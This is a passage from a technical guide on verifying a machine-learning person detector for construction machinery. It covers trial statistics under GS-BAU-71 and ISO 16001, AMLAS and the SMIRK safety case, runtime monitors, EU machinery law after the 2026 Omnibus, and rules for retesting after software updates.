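For the first stage, the engineers replay recorded encounters at the original ten images a second and log when each warning comes. They should run the test for a whole shift in a heated chamber, with all the machine's other programs running, and report the slowest warnings as well as the average. A stall in one encounter in 200 would cause 50 late warnings in 10,000 encounters, about six times the limit, but would hardly change the average. Comparing the boxes with those from the developers' computer also shows whether the conversion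 to the smaller processor changed the results.

### Hardware in the loop

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the real control unit sits on a bench with its wiring and buzzer. A computer feeds images into the camera input and simulates signals such as reverse gear and speed. The tester can cause faults that would be dangerous or awkward to produce on a working machine, such as a broken wire or a drop in voltage when the engine starts.

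The international standard ISO 16001, *Earth-moving machinery* (2017), requires systems that detect objects around such machines to check themselves continuously and report failures, including wire breaks and short circuits. A frozen image is harder to notice than these faults. If the camera keeps sending its last picture of an empty yard, the wiring is intact and the detector correctly reports nobody in that picture. The bench test shows whether the software recognises that successive images are identical. Sensor noise makes this almost impossible in real images.

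### Offline results against closed-loop simulation

In a closed-loop simulation, the system's output changes the simulated scene, which produces the next image. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) compares closed-loop testing with offline testing, using three publicly available networks that turn images from a car's front camera into steering angles.

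The researchers first checked whether simulated images were a fair substitute for real ones. They matched 92 simulated drives with stretches of a real recording that had similar steering angles. For two networks, Autumn and Komanda, the average steering errors on simulated and real images were within 2.5° of each other in over 95% of the pairs. For the third, Chauffeur, they were this close in only 66% of the pairs.

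They then generated 90 scenarios that together covered every combination of values for any two of 32 features, such as weather and road shape. Offline, a network passed a scenario if its average steering error was below 2.5°. Online, it steered the simulated car and passed if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane's centre. The two limits are roughly equivalent, because a car travelling 2.5° off course at 30 km/h drifts about a metre in 2.7 s.

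| Network | Passed both | Passed offline only | Passed online only | Failed both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 |

The two kinds of test disagreed in 46%, 63% and 60% of the scenarios. In 150 of the 152 disagreements, the offline result was more favorable. The other two were borderline cases in which the simulated road was too short for the car to drift further.

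In one scenario, the steering error stayed below 1° in every image, but the car still drifted more than 1.5 m from the centre. Small errors in the same direction add up when each one moves the car. The offline test could not show this effect because each image came from a car that was still on course, regardless of the network's earlier outputs.

An offline failure was therefore a reliable warning, since 74 of the 76 scenarios that failed offline also failed online. An offline pass was weak evidence that the networks would pass online, because 77% of the scenarios they passed offline failed online, compared with 83% of all scenarios. These networks drove poorly, and better ones might give a different proportion. Ul Haq and colleagues also looked for conditions in which an offline test could replace an online one. They ran more than 700 scenarios in total, over about 350 hours, but their best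 rule for predicting agreement was right only 71% of the time.

These percentages don't apply to the construction machine, because its detector doesn't steer. Its outputs affect later images only through the driver, but that influence can still cause faults that an offline test doesn't reveal. When the buzzer sounds, the driver brakes and the rear dips. A worker 9.5 m away then appears outside the zone, so the buzzer stops and the driver may release the brake. A simulation can repeat this encounter with many reaction times and ground surfaces if its model of the machine includes the dip.

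### A staged trial under GS-BAU-71

The German certification body DGUV Test sets out a procedure for trials with a real machine and person in *Principles for the testing of Person Detection Systems for Mobile Machinery* (2026). The document, known as GS-BAU-71, has applied since February 2026. The detection system must cover at least a zone that starts 1 m from the machine and extends to 10 m from the sensor. The machine stands still on flat ground. For each trial, the tester covers the sensor, has the person or object put in place and then uncovers the sensor.

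| Part | Positions | What the tester varies | Condition for passing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person in full view | At least 20, including three at the shortest distance and three at the longest | With a high-visibility vest and helmet, then without; facing the sensor, side-on or facing away; standing or, except at the shortest distance, kneeling | Detection and a warning every time |
| Person partly hidden | At least 10 | Clothing and orientation as above; standing, with about a third of the body behind a pillar or board | Detection and a warning every time |
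| Cylinder 80 to 100 cm high | At least 10 | With and without a high-visibility vest | No detection as a person and no such warning |

The test person is between 1.50 m and 1.90 m tall and wears everyday clothes. The tester also samples different vest colours, artificial light, and low and high camera mountings.

The exact number of trials depends on how one reads the text, but the part with the person in full view has at least 86. At each of the three nearest positions, the person takes three orientations, with and without the vest and helmet, which makes 18 trials in total. At each of the other 17 positions, the person takes two of six poses, chosen at random, again with and without the vest and helmet, which makes another 68.

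This is enough to expose a gross weakness. A detector that never finds kneeling people is practically certain to fail, because the tester is bound to draw kneeling poses at some of the 17 positions. But a moderately bad detector that misses the person in 1% of trials has a 42% chance of passing all 86.

Even if the trials were independent and random, passing all 86 would show only that the miss rate is below about 3.4%, with 95% confidence. That is 43 times the construction machine's limit of 8 in 10,000. The trials are neither independent nor random, because the tester follows a plan and the same person may take part in every trial, on one site and one day. With a correlation of just 0.1 between results, the 86 trials would provide only about as much information as nine independent ones, and the upper bound on the miss rate would rise to 28%.

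### How the 300 ms limit is checked

The tester can take the detection time from the manufacturer's documents, where it must be no more than 300 ms. The practical trial requires only that the tester perceive no delay between uncovering the sensor and the warning.

Suppose the tester notices only delays of more than half a second. The detector then has four images in which to find the person, instead of two. If it misses the person in 20% of images, and the misses are independent, it fails to warn within half a second in 0.16% of trials and has an 87% probability of passing all 86. If the tester enforced the 300 ms limit, that probability would be 3%. The manufacturer should therefore measure the delay, for example by filming the sensor and a lamp wired to the buzzer at 240 frames a second, which shows the delay to within about 4 ms.

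### What the German trial leaves out

GS-BAU-71 specifies light between 50 and 80,000 lux and rules out heavy rain, dust, fog and smoke during the trial. The machine does not move, so the trial does not test motion blur, braking or the growing delay during a long approach. It also leaves out people who bend, crouch or wear protective suits. The illustrative ODD for the construction machine includes light up to 100,000 lux and people who are half hidden, so the manufacturer needs further trials even for its own stated conditions.

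These omissions are easier to understand given that the trial is meant to assess an assistance system. A system must pass the trial to be eligible for a safety award from BG BAU, the German accident insurer for the construction industry. The trial is based on DGUV Test's general *Principles for the testing and certification of safety-related assistance systems* (2026), which sorts these systems into classes from A to E. A system that only warns of people is in class B. One that also brakes is in class D if the manufacturer relies on it to reduce the machine's risks, and in class C otherwise.

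In classes A to C, the user keeps full responsibility, and the system needs no performance level or safety integrity level. Class D systems must meet the full functional safety requirements. DGUV Test considers its assistance principles insufficient on their own if the hazard analysis relies on the camera for a required risk reduction.

The assessment also changes when a machine has no driver. *Driverless mobile machines* (2025), an article from the German occupational safety body KAN, states that technical measures can't fully eliminate collisions with machines that have drivers, so the driver is responsible for safe use. For driverless machines, the article calls for organisational measures, such as keeping the work area largely clear, because safety equipment can't yet cover every situation.

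### Comparison with ISO 16001

GS-BAU-71 follows an annex of ISO 16001 on cameras that recognise people by their shape, and adapts it to the intended working environment. Both include the 300 ms limit. ISO 16001 applies to more technologies, including radar and ultrasound, and covers installation in more detail. For example, the alarm in the cab must be at least 3 dB louder than the noise there at full engine speed without load, and the mounting must limit shock and vibration. The operator's manual must state the system's weather limits.

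The German document is stricter about switching off the alarm. ISO 16001 allows the driver to switch it off with two or more separate actions, whereas DGUV Test does not allow anyone to switch off the acoustic warning while person detection is active. Neither document limits the number of false alarms per shift. ISO 16001 says that manufacturers should minimise false signals and that drivers may ignore an alarm that sounds too often without need. The German trial with the cylinder has at least 20 placements, but the construction machine's camera records 288,000 images in a shift.

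ISO 16001 lists the machine's speed and stopping distance among the points to consider when choosing a system, and says that no device works perfectly in all situations. For trials with a moving machine, the manufacturer can consult a separate standard, ISO 21815-3. It is part of ISO's *Earth-moving machinery* series on collision warning and avoidance, and covers both forward and reverse motion and systems that slow or stop the machine.

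### Field trials without control of the machine

In a supervised field trial, the manufacturer first installs the system on working machines with the buzzer off and records when it would have sounded. The driver works as if the system weren't there. This exposes the detector to real dust and vibration, and to people who aren't posing for a test, before anyone relies on it.

As with the ordinary-use test set, the engineers need a record of encounters that doesn't come from the detector itself. Ten machines working 40 hours a week for four weeks produce about 32,000 encounters. If each machine stays on one site, and results from the same site have a correlation of 0.01, these encounters provide only as much information as about 970 independent ones. The machines should therefore change sites during the trial.

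Drivers can't respond to a silent system, so the engineers need a second phase with the buzzer on. They should log the time from each warning until the driver first brakes, and check whether drivers look behind them less often than before. If they do, the product may have made some encounters more dangerous even though the detector works well.

A company that lets a prototype control a machine in a trial also has to monitor the supervisor's attention while the trial is running. In the Tempe crash, the operator was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB found that she looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one and rarely reviewed the camera recordings of its operators.

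### Smoke, dust and the system's own limits

Even a product in regular use can meet a condition that earlier tests didn't cover. In July 2026, Zoox recalled the software on 105 driverless taxis because it might not detect and respond to heavy smoke. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), published by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, an empty taxi drove into a fire scene on 20 June that was hidden by smoke and not marked with cones. The taxi braked hard, tried to steer away and stopped. Nobody was hurt. Zoox found no other event of this kind and released new software on 15 July.

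NHTSA is also investigating Tesla's driver assistance system. In a letter dated 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked about a possible failure to detect reduced visibility and alert the driver in time. The *PE24031 Close Resume*, a summary of the previous stage, reports nine incidents, one of them fatal. The investigation alone doesn't establish a defect.

In both cases, the system has to recognise when conditions are too poor for it to work. GS-BAU-71 also requires that the driver be able to tell when person detection has stopped working, for example because of the surroundings. The manufacturer of the construction machine should test this function separately. In a dust cloud, engineers can measure the visibility at which the detector starts to miss people and the visibility at which the fault light comes on. If the detector starts missing people at 15 m visibility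 but the light comes on only at 8 m, the driver gets no indication of the problem in between.

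## Assembling the evidence for release and keeping it valid

After the trials on the finished machine, the manufacturer has a miss rate from recordings, results from staged walk-ins, timing logs and notes from the field trial. Someone has to decide whether these results justify selling the machine and be able to explain the decision to an assessor or, after an accident, to a court. Safety engineers do this with a safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) uses a common definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

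### Claim, argument, evidence and doubt

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "the perception component misses people in at most 8 of 10,000 encounters within the ODD". The evidence is a test result, and the argument is the reasoning that connects the result to the claim. A test of 3,744 encounters without a miss supports this claim only if the engineers drew the encounters at random, found them without the detector's help and labelled them correctly. Each of these conditions becomes a smaller claim that needs its own evidence. The safety case also states any doubts that remain.

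For the construction machine, part of the case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Why it supports the claim | Remaining doubt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At most 8 missed encounters in 10,000 | 3,744 random encounters without a miss | A detector worse than the limit would pass at most one such test in 20 | Encounters on one site resemble each other, and some sites refused recording |
| At most 1% of kneeling people missed | 299 walk-ins without a miss | Same reasoning, for one posture | Volunteers may kneel differently from people laying pipes |
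| Warning within 300 ms | Timing logs from a full shift in a heated chamber | Same processor and software as in the product | Later software may slow the processor |
| Drivers react in time | Field trial with the buzzer on | Real drivers doing real work | Drivers may pay less attention after some months |
| The tested version is the one delivered | Digital fingerprints of weights and software | Any change alters the fingerprint | The camera supplier controls the camera's firmware |

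For each doubt, the manufacturer can test more, restrict the operational design domain or accept the risk. If it accepts the risk, a named person should sign the decision.

### The six stages of AMLAS

Hawkins and colleagues, from the University of York, wrote AMLAS as a guide to the part of the safety case that concerns a learned component. It has six stages:

1. **Scope:** the engineers take the safety requirements from the hazard analysis and decide which of them the learned component must fulfil.
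2. **Requirements:** they turn these into measurable requirements for the network.
3. **Data:** they specify, collect and check separate data for development, internal testing and final verification.
4. **Learning:** the developers train the network, record their decisions and test it on the internal test data.
5. **Verification:** other people test it on data the developers have never seen.
6. **Deployment:** the engineers build the network into the product, test it in realistic scenarios and plan for wrong outputs.

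Each stage ends with a template for an argument, which the engineers fill in with their own evidence. A bad result in one stage can send them back to an earlier one.

AMLAS also requires two logs that many companies don't keep. The verification log records which tests the team ran and how it kept the verification data away from the developers. The erroneous behaviour log lists the wrong outputs the engineers expect, so they can plan a response to each. For the construction machine, one entry might be that the detector loses people who bend down behind a pallet, and the response might be to keep the buzzer on for two seconds after the detector loses someone.

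AMLAS doesn't set a pass mark and relies on the hazard analysis to define acceptable risk, so a company can complete every stage with weak evidence. Some of the guide's examples also need care. It lists neuron coverage as possible verification evidence, although the experiments described earlier found hardly any link between coverage and faults. In another example, a car compensates for a detector with 80% accuracy by taking the majority result from several consecutive images, which works only to the extent that the errors in those images are independent. Hawkins and colleagues are more cautious about mathematical proofs. Engineers may be able to prove that a network's answer for one image stays the same if no pixel value changes by more than 0.06, but Hawkins and colleagues point out that this reveals little about how the network performs in rain.

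### SMIRK, a published safety case

Companies rarely publish their safety cases. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published a complete one for a machine-learning component in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, along with the code, images and test reports. SMIRK is an emergency braking system that a Swedish research institute and several companies built to stop a simulated car from hitting pedestrians. Its developers warn against ever using it in a real car.

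SMIRK's radar looks for objects that the car would hit within four seconds. When it finds one, a YOLO detector checks the latest camera image for a pedestrian. If the detector finds one, a second network checks whether the figure resembles the training data, and a set of rules rejects implausible detections, such as pedestrians in the air. The car brakes only if the detection passes both checks.

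The team kept the ODD as small as possible: a rural road in clear daylight, no other traffic, a clean camera, a maximum speed of 70 km/h and at most one pedestrian, who is upright. Even so, the safety case needed all 34 documents, data sets and other items that AMLAS prescribes.

In its hazard analysis, the team identified two dangers: the system could miss a pedestrian, or it could brake for something that wasn't one. The team considered false braking harder to control, because a driver can brake for a pedestrian the system has missed but can't counteract sudden braking.

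The images show eight figures from the simulator's catalogue in 4,928 scenarios, plus 100 scenarios with shapes such as cones and pyramids. No figure appears in more than one of the three data sets. One company led the training, and engineers from another tested the network on 208,884 verification images, in which the only people are a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. These are the main results:

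| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With the check for unfamiliar figures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

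SMIRK checks for unfamiliar figures with an autoencoder, which reproduces the contents of the detector's bounding box badly if they differ from the training data. If the reproduction error exceeds a threshold, SMIRK ignores the detection and leaves the braking to the driver.

This check was necessary to meet the limit on false detections, which fell from 330 to 23. But the number of missed pedestrians within 50 m rose from 165 to 2,927. About half of the 330 false detections were real children whose boxes were badly placed, so braking for them would have been correct.

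Borg and colleagues identify children as the most difficult group and show that SMIRK meets its requirements for them. At close range, however, SMIRK does much worse on the construction worker. He is the only man in the verification data, and the number of times SMIRK missed him rose from 54 without the check to 2,600 with it. Children account for 249 of the 2,927 misses within 50 m and the woman for at most 87, which leaves at least 2,591 for him. If the three figures appear equally often at that range, as they do overall, SMIRK misses him in about 9% of images, above the 7% limit. This is probably because nobody in the training data wore work clothes.

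The last row of the table also contains a discrepancy. The written requirement allows two or more misses in up to 1% of sequences, but the test used a limit of 3%. The result of 2.3% passes the test but fails the written requirement. An assessor should have questioned the team's conclusion that SMIRK had met all its requirements. Outsiders can find such problems only because the team published so much.

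In whole-system tests, SMIRK braked in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and in none of the 13 with a shape. The results were the same when the team varied the numerical settings by up to 10%. Two of the 25 pedestrian scenarios still ended in a collision. In one, the car slowed only from 16.00 m/s to 15.99 m/s before hitting the pedestrian, but SMIRK passed because it was required only to start braking. Even if the 50 pedestrian runs had been random and independent, they would rule out only failure rates above 5.8%.

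Borg and colleagues report other limits. The simulated scenes contain only what the team put there, so the network had little chance to mistake anything else for a person. All pedestrians have the same radar signature. The autoencoder is unreliable for objects closer than 10 m, so SMIRK switches it off at that range. Industry partners were also reluctant to be named anywhere that might suggest liability, so the team largely removed the record of who contributed what, which would be a serious gap in a real safety case.

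### Runtime monitors

SMIRK's autoencoder is a runtime monitor, a separate check that runs while the product is in use. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, distinguish internal monitors, which are part of the network, from external ones, which examine the network's input, internal activity or output. An internal monitor might be an extra output that estimates the network's uncertainty.

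They also distinguish the situations that a monitor may have to recognise:

| Situation | Example on a building site | Possible monitor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error on a familiar image | A worker in plain view gets no box | Comparison with a second sensor |
| Unknown kind of object | A dog runs behind the machine | Check for unfamiliar objects |
| Degraded image | Fog, mud or a failing sensor | Check of contrast and sharpness |
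| Familiar object with unusual features | A worker in a white protective suit | Comparison with a second sensor |
| Deliberate deception | Someone attaches a pattern that misleads the network | A defence designed for this attack |

Much of the research aims to recognise images that differ from the training data. Ferreira and colleagues object that a model can be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about a familiar one. They recommend judging a monitor by how many wrong predictions it catches. SMIRK supports their view, since its monitor rejected a construction worker whom the detector had correctly found.

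SMIRK's monitor also checks only what is inside the detector's boxes, so it can remove false alarms but can't find a person the detector missed. For the construction machine, preventing misses matters more than removing false alarms, because its buzzer doesn't brake the machine and a false warning is much less dangerous than a missing one. Anything unfamiliar behind the machine should therefore trigger a warning.

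Suppose the manufacturer adds a radar and a lamp that lights up when the radar finds an object within 10 m but the camera reports nobody. In a test of 1,000 difficult walk-ins, the camera's detector and the radar each miss 50 people, or 5%. Both miss the same 15 people, because both sensors have trouble with people behind pallets. The combined miss rate is therefore 1.5%, whereas it would be 0.25% if the errors were independent. The engineers could measure the combined rate only by testing both sensors on the same walk-ins.

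The lamp also needs a test for false alarms, because a lamp that is always lit catches every miss but is useless. If fences and skips light the lamp three times an hour, the driver sees 24 false signals per shift and will soon ignore it. Ferreira and colleagues give a similar reason why a car can't stop for every object a laser detects.

A monitor also takes time. In the construction machine, a detection in the second image triggers the buzzer after 280 ms. If a monitor had to approve each detection and took 30 ms, the warning would come after 310 ms, which is too late. A monitor that can only add warnings doesn't cause this delay.

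Good detectors make monitors hard to test because they produce few misses for the monitor to catch. For engineers to show with 95% confidence that a monitor catches at least 90% of misses, it has to catch 29 out of 29. A detector exactly at the limit of 8 misses per 10,000 encounters would need about 36,000 encounters to produce 29 misses. The engineers therefore have to use hard cases, and the result applies only to those cases.

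### What the standards require and where they stand

No current standard provides a complete recipe for testing a learned safety function. These are the main documents:

| Document | Subject | Status | Use for the construction machine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI and functional safety | Technical report, published in January 2024 | Checklist of risks and methods |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 series | Successor with more detailed guidance | In development in October 2026 | Preview of future expectations |
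| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Published in 2024 | A cycle of testing and revision to borrow |
| IEC TS 62998-1 | Sensors that protect people near machines | Published in 2019 | Failure rates for sensors |

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), is a technical report, which gives information but sets no requirements, so nobody can certify a product as complying with it. It notes that some functional safety standards explicitly forbid the use of AI. Its chapter on testing covers data preparation, the choice of metrics, tests of the whole system, virtual and physical trials, and feedback from incidents.

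The report also proposes sorting uses of AI by their effect on safety. At level A1, the AI is part of the safety system and can make decisions automatically. At A2, it is part of the system but can't make such decisions, as with some diagnostic functions. Level B covers AI used only during development, such as a tool for selecting test images. At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly. This level also includes AI that provides additional protection and whose failure isn't critical to the acceptable level of risk. At level D, the AI is isolated from the safety function and has no effect on it. The construction machine's detector could be at level C if the hazard analysis would be acceptable without it, but belongs at A1 if the analysis relies on it.

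The scheme's second axis is the technology. Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review under existing functional safety standards. A trained person detector hardly qualifies, because nobody can fully specify what a person looks like.

BSI, the British standards body, describes the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series as a guide for developers who include AI in safety functions. A joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing it. The part with examples, titled *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, was a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026. Drafts at that stage can still change considerably, so a manufacturer can use them for planning but shouldn't claim compliance with them, and should check their status again shortly before releasing its product.

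The other two documents need adapting or supplementing. ISO/PAS 8800 was written for cars, though Kurzidem and colleagues borrowed its cycle for their factory robot. IEC TS 62998-1 is closer to the construction machine's purpose, but a sensor's failure rate still has to come from a test. Engineers disagree about whether such rates suit a trained network.

### European law after the 2026 Omnibus

The Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, replaces the Machinery Directive and, as corrected in 2023, applies from 20 January 2027. Its Annex I requires a notified body, an assessor authorised by a member state, to examine safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Lawyers and engineers can disagree about whether this wording covers a network whose weights no longer change after the sale. A manufacturer should settle the question with a notified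 body early, because the answer determines who has to see the evidence.

The AI Act originally set a second group of requirements for AI safety components in machinery that needed such an outside assessment, covering data governance, bias, cybersecurity and quality management, among other matters. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026, amended both laws in July and removed machinery from the rules that apply directly. The European Commission now has until August 2028 to add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation through a delegated act, which changes details of a law without redrafting all of it.

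Lawmakers wanted to simplify the rules and avoid duplication between the two laws. Parts of the machinery industry had lobbied for this to improve European competitiveness. The argument for a single law is reasonable, since a small manufacturer would otherwise have to describe the same camera under two sets of rules.

The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) objects in an opinion piece published by Social Europe, which describes a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind a stack of boxes, with no record of why. The ETUC argues that the AI Act already had ways to prevent duplication, and that workers have lost specific protections until the new ones arrive. Manufacturers can rely on the AI Act's standards in the meantime, but a standard can't create a duty that the law doesn't contain. The ETUC also fears that lawmakers will narrow the definition of a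 safety component until systems like the forklift's fall outside it.

The ETUC is right that there is a gap and that nobody yet knows what will fill it. But the forklift example overstates the gap, because the manufacturer still has to assess the machine's risks and make it safe under machinery law. The 2023 text of the Machinery Regulation also requires machines with self-evolving behaviour to record data on safety-related decisions and keep it for a year. But these records are for the authorities, so they may not help the driver or a safety representative, the people the ETUC is concerned about.

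A manufacturer that will sell the same machine for ten years shouldn't wait until 2028 to record where its images came from, who labelled them and which groups of people they include. Reconstructing this information later would be expensive and sometimes impossible.

### What an outside assessor can accept

An assessor can't repeat all the manufacturer's tests. Suppose the manufacturer reports no misses in 3,744 encounters, and the assessor replays 299 of them, chosen at random, and finds no mistakes. The assessor can then be 95% confident that no more than 1% of the results are wrong. But 1% of 3,744 is 37 encounters, and the system would have failed the test if it had missed even once.

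The assessor therefore has to examine how the manufacturer produced the result. A convincing file contains the dated test plan, the list of recording hours from which the engineers drew the sample, the labelling instructions, every test run, including the failed ones, and the fingerprint of the tested software. The assessor should be able to choose any encounter in the report and find its recording, its label and the detector's output. A pass in the German trial GS-BAU-71 can be part of the file, but it doesn't replace the estimate of the miss rate.

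Certification companies are starting to offer help with the statistics. In October 2026, TÜV SÜD and the software company QuantPi announced a partnership for testing AI in machines and robots. They say QuantPi's platform can describe a system's behaviour with statistical guarantees and needs no access to the network's weights or training data. QuantPi's chief executive says a notified body for machinery has formally recognised the company's evidence.

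These are the companies' own claims about a service they sell. The announcement doesn't name a tested product or give a sample size or miss rate. It says that QuantPi's quality management is "aligned" with ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories, but alignment isn't the same as accreditation.

The approach is useful to a buyer whose supplier delivers only a closed file. But a confidence interval doesn't correct for a badly chosen sample, wrong labels or test images that were also used in training. A manufacturer that uses such a service should therefore ask who selected and labelled the images, and how the tester ruled out overlap with the training data.

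### What to retest after a change

The safety case covers one version of the product in stated conditions. Hawkins and colleagues require engineers to repeat the deployment stage for every update, and also to monitor whether their assumptions about the system and its surroundings still hold. For the construction machine, the rules might be:

| Change | What may differ | What to repeat |
| --- | --- | --- |
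| New weights or confidence threshold | Any result, including ones that used to be good | Every group of hard cases, the miss-rate test, false alarms and timing |
| New processor or compression | Scores near the threshold, delays | The same tests, plus the shift in the heated chamber |
| New camera, lens or mounting | Every image | All tests, with new recordings |
| New camera firmware | Exposure, noise and sharpness | Old and new firmware side by side; all tests if the results differ |
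| New type of site | Backgrounds, clothing, how often people kneel | Comparison with the ODD, then a trial with the buzzer off |
| New season | Light, clothing and dirt | Walk-ins in any condition missing from the test set |

Testing a new network takes less work than testing a new camera, because the engineers can replay stored recordings. After changing the camera, they need about 187 more hours of recorded work to obtain 3,744 encounters. The final miss-rate test of a new network still needs a sealed set.

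A one-week trial of one machine at a new site can reveal a serious problem there but can't confirm that the machine meets the requirement. The machine has about 800 encounters in a 40-hour week. Even if the detector misses nobody, this rules out only miss rates above about 0.4%, which is nearly five times the limit.

The network must not continue learning on the customer's machine. ISO/IEC TR 5469 warns that continuous improvement gradually moves a system's behaviour away from what engineers tested. The manufacturer can collect images from the field, but should train the next version at the factory and test it before installing it.

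### An update that improves the average

Suppose the developers retrain the construction machine's detector because it misses too many people beside bright headlights. The engineers replay the same 1,000 hard-case encounters through both versions:

| Group | Encounters | Missed by the old version | Missed by the new version | Old recall | New recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Upright people beside headlights | 800 | 40 | 16 | 95% | 98% |
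| Kneeling people | 200 | 10 | 24 | 95% | 88% |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 40 | 95% | 96% |

The average has risen by one point, so the update would pass a release rule based on it. To check whether the drop for kneeling people could be due to chance, the engineers compare the two versions encounter by encounter. The new version misses 18 kneeling people whom the old one found and finds four whom the old one missed. If both versions were equally good at detecting kneeling people, a split at least this uneven would occur in about 0.4% of comparisons.

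If 1% of ordinary encounters are with kneeling people and 0.1% are with upright people beside headlights, the expected misses in use are:

| | Old version | New version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kneeling people missed, per 10,000 encounters | 5.0 | 12.0 |
| People beside headlights missed, per 10,000 encounters | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Total | 5.5 | 12.2 |

Even if the detector misses nobody else, the update takes the machine from below the limit of 8 to well above it. The average did not show this because people beside headlights make up 80% of the hard-case set but are much rarer than kneeling people in actual use.

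The engineers should set the rule for rejecting an update before they see its results. The rule should require the estimated total to stay below the limit. It should also cover drops in single groups, but rejecting every apparent drop would block many good updates. If the engineers compare 20 independent groups and flag any drop that chance would produce 5% of the time, they will flag at least one group in 64% of harmless updates. When a group shows a suspicious drop, they should therefore run new walk-ins with that group before anyone decides. In this case the estimated total already exceeds the limit, so the manufacturer rejects the update.

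The developers can add more images of kneeling people to the training data and retrain the detector. The engineers then have to test every group, because retraining may have made it worse at something else. Customers keep the old version until a new one passes. The manufacturer records which version each machine runs, since the 2023 text of the Machinery Regulation requires a log of safety software versions to be kept for five years after each upload.
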